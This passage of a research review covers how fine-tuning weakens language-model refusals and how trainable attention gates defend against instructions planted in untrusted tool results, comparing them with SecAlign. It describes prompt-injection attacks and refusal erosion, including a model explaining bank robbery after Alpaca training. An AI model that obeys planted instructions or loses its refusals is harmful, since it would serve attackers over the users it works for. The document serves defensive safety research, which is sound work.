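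Changing the attention matrices is therefore enough to weaken refusals, even if later feed-forward layers produce the refusal. But the adapters also changed the value and output matrices, which a loss on a head's attention weights doesn't train directly. An experiment with adapters on only the query and key matrices would be closer to attention supervision.

The choice of training data made a large difference to refusals. In the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Medical exam questions never did, and school mathematics did so in only one model. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused to explain how to rob a bank after training on the mathematics problems, but not after training on Alpaca. Questions about documents, with short factual answers, may be closer to the exam questions than to Alpaca. If so, ordinary fine-tuning on them would weaken refusals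 little, and a drop in refusals after attention supervision would be easier to attribute to the attention loss.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models' internal vectors still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two using the original model's vectors, then applied it unchanged to each fine-tuned model. At the last word of the request, it separated them as well as before in every model, but at the last marker before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

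The model still represents the harm at the position where it reads the request, but less strongly at the position where the answer starts. Attention carrying less information between the two positions would produce this pattern. Consistent with this, the output of the attention layers at the last marker separated the requests less well (48% of the original, against 80% where refusals held up). But the feed-forward output dropped even more, and a classifier retrained on each fine-tuned model recovered part of the loss. The researchers make no claim about which change causes the weaker refusals.

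The missing test of attention supervision will need several training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. A 9-point difference between one run with an attention loss and one without could therefore be chance. They also found that training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on answers written by people. This would favour methods such as RetMask, whose preferred answers come from the model itself.

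### Why unrelated training can reach safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a general account that applies to any training loss. They start from a matrix F much like the one above. A small weight change Δ damages safety by about

½ Δ′FΔ

F has large eigenvalues in only a few directions, so safety is sensitive to only a few kinds of weight change. The gradient g of an unrelated task is probably almost perpendicular to these directions, so we might expect training on that task to change the weights very little along them.

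But the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weight change is about

−t g + (t²/2) H g

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Even if g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, Hg may not be. The movement along them then grows with t², and the damage, which depends on its square, grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would make the damage 16 times as large.

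The proof covers only the start of training, and only if the gradient bends in this way. Springer and colleagues allow for a small initial overlap ε with the sensitive directions. If γ is the strength of the bend, their lower bound on the movement is γt²/2 − εt, leaving out smaller terms. This bound is negative until t = 2ε/γ, so it doesn't guarantee any damage before then. They didn't measure γ in a real model because doing so takes too much computation. Their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable therefore goes further than their evidence.

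The experiments also gave mixed results. After training with adapters on 100 mathematics problems, the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's answers rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed at 1.1. A score measuring the overlap between the weight change and F mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from harmless ones when all parameters were trainable, but it did not when adapters were used.

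Checking an attention loss for overlap with the directions that matter for refusals only at the start of training isn't enough. Its updates might barely overlap with those directions at first and still drift into them later. The theory gives no reason to expect more drift from an attention loss than from the ordinary output loss.

### Heads of Security

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) change attention to control whose instructions a model follows. The application labels every token by its source. The system instruction, the user's messages and the model's own text are trusted, while results from tools such as web search are untrusted. Chat markers, including the opening marker that usually serves as the attention sink, form a separate group. These labels are separate from relevance labels, so a web page can be both relevant and untrusted.

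Each head has nine gates, one for each combination of the group it reads from and the group it is reading at. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed as a sigmoid σ(g) of a trainable number g. The method adds log σ(g) to the attention score, which multiplies the token's weight by σ(g) before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, a head at a trusted position might change like this:

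| Group | Weight before | Gate | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted text | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.77 |
| Untrusted text | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Chat markers | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.15 |

Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so the method trains 46,080 numbers and freezes everything else. Training uses direct preference optimisation, as in RetMask, on pairs of answers to prompts with an instruction planted in the untrusted text. The preferred answer follows the user, and the rejected one follows the planted instruction. There is no attention loss or target for the attention weights, so the gates learn whatever redistribution of attention makes the preferred answers more likely.

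The gates made both models in the study much harder to mislead with planted instructions. In most tests they worked at least as well as SecAlign, a fine-tuned defence. SecAlign learns from similar preference data but trains adapters with 349 million parameters on the query and value matrices and the feed-forward layers. The two defences had very different side effects. The scores below show the percentage of questions Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly, and "examples" are worked questions that come before the real one.

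| Test | No defence | Gates | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, no examples | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples in one message | 56.3 | 54.8 | 16.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples in separate turns | 59.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.7 | 93.2 | 2.0 |

SecAlign kept the knowledge these tests require, since it did as well as the original model when neither was given examples. With examples in the same message, it often answered one of them instead of the final question. When each example had its own turn, SecAlign scored almost as well as the gates. The gap between 54.8% and 16.1% therefore comes mostly from which instruction the model follows.

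The same problem appeared in conversations. Shilov and colleagues gave the models three unrelated tasks in three turns, one of which included untrusted data. The original model completed 97% to 100% of the tasks, and the gated model did about as well. When the data came in the second turn, SecAlign completed only 43% of the tasks in that turn. When the data came in the first turn, it completed 71% and 82% of the tasks in the next two, although those came entirely from the user. Training SecAlign to ignore planted instructions had also taught it to ignore some of the user's. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then how to make chocolate chip cookies, and SecAlign answered the second request with a recipe for pad thai.

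The researchers blame narrow training data. Both defences were trained on single-turn conversations, so a model could learn habits that work only in that format. They argue that the adapters, unlike the gates, were flexible enough to learn such habits. They add that more varied data might fix the problem in SecAlign.

### What the gates learned

Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model notice planted instructions. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, the other model in the study, to summarise emails containing such instructions, and counted how often it warned the user.

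| Active gates | Emails with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Only in heads that attend more to untrusted text | 28.2% |
| Only in heads that attend less to it | 3.6% |
| All | 3.1% |

The result supports their suspicion, but with the full defence the model was also much less likely to tell the user about the planted instruction. Every version followed that instruction in fewer than 1% of cases. Attending less to suspicious text may help a model resist it but also make the model less likely to report it.

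When the researchers reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head, GPT-OSS-20B completed 50.8% of one set of tasks. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% and was slightly better protected. The model apparently needs some heads to attend to untrusted text to complete its tasks. An attention loss that draws every head towards a passage would also ignore these differences between heads.

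The method has limits. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, and some tasks require the model to follow outside instructions, such as a software installation guide. The researchers also point out that no finite set of tests can prove a defence secure. They don't report whether the gates change refusals of harmful requests from the user, whose messages count as trusted.

### A safe place or a small change?

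The results could mean that attention is a safe place to intervene, or that changing only 46,080 numbers can do little damage. The comparison with SecAlign doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two defences differ both in where they intervene and in how many numbers they change.

The question-answering tests mark the whole prompt as trusted, so five of the nine gates in each head, those that involve untrusted text, never act. Only the other four, which involve trusted text and chat markers, can affect the score. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro is therefore high partly because most of what the gates learned has no effect on such prompts. SecAlign's adapters, by contrast, change the computation for every prompt.

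The gates sometimes lowered performance when untrusted text was present, even when it contained no planted instructions. Under those conditions, Llama completed 33.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, which require tools, without a defence, 18.3% with the gates and 41.7% with SecAlign. On AgentDojo, a similar set, the gates raised the figure from 53.7% to 58.5%, and SecAlign raised it to 67.0%. The gates' advantage in conversations and on questions with examples didn't extend to tool use.

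Other results suggest that neither training only attention nor adjusting few parameters is enough to make a change safe. Cao and colleagues weakened refusals by training only attention matrices. The version that treated all heads alike had one adjustable number, but at its strongest setting GPT-OSS-20B completed only 2.7% of AgentDyn tasks with planted instructions present, compared with 47.3% without a defence.

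A better test would be to train about 46,080 numbers in the feed-forward layers, and separately train large adapters on the queries and keys, using the same preference data for both. Until someone does this, the most plausible explanation is that training had limited freedom to change the model, and that the gates mostly act only when the prompt contains untrusted text. Attention supervision usually has neither protection. It changes query and key matrices that the model uses for every prompt, including a harmful request with no documents.
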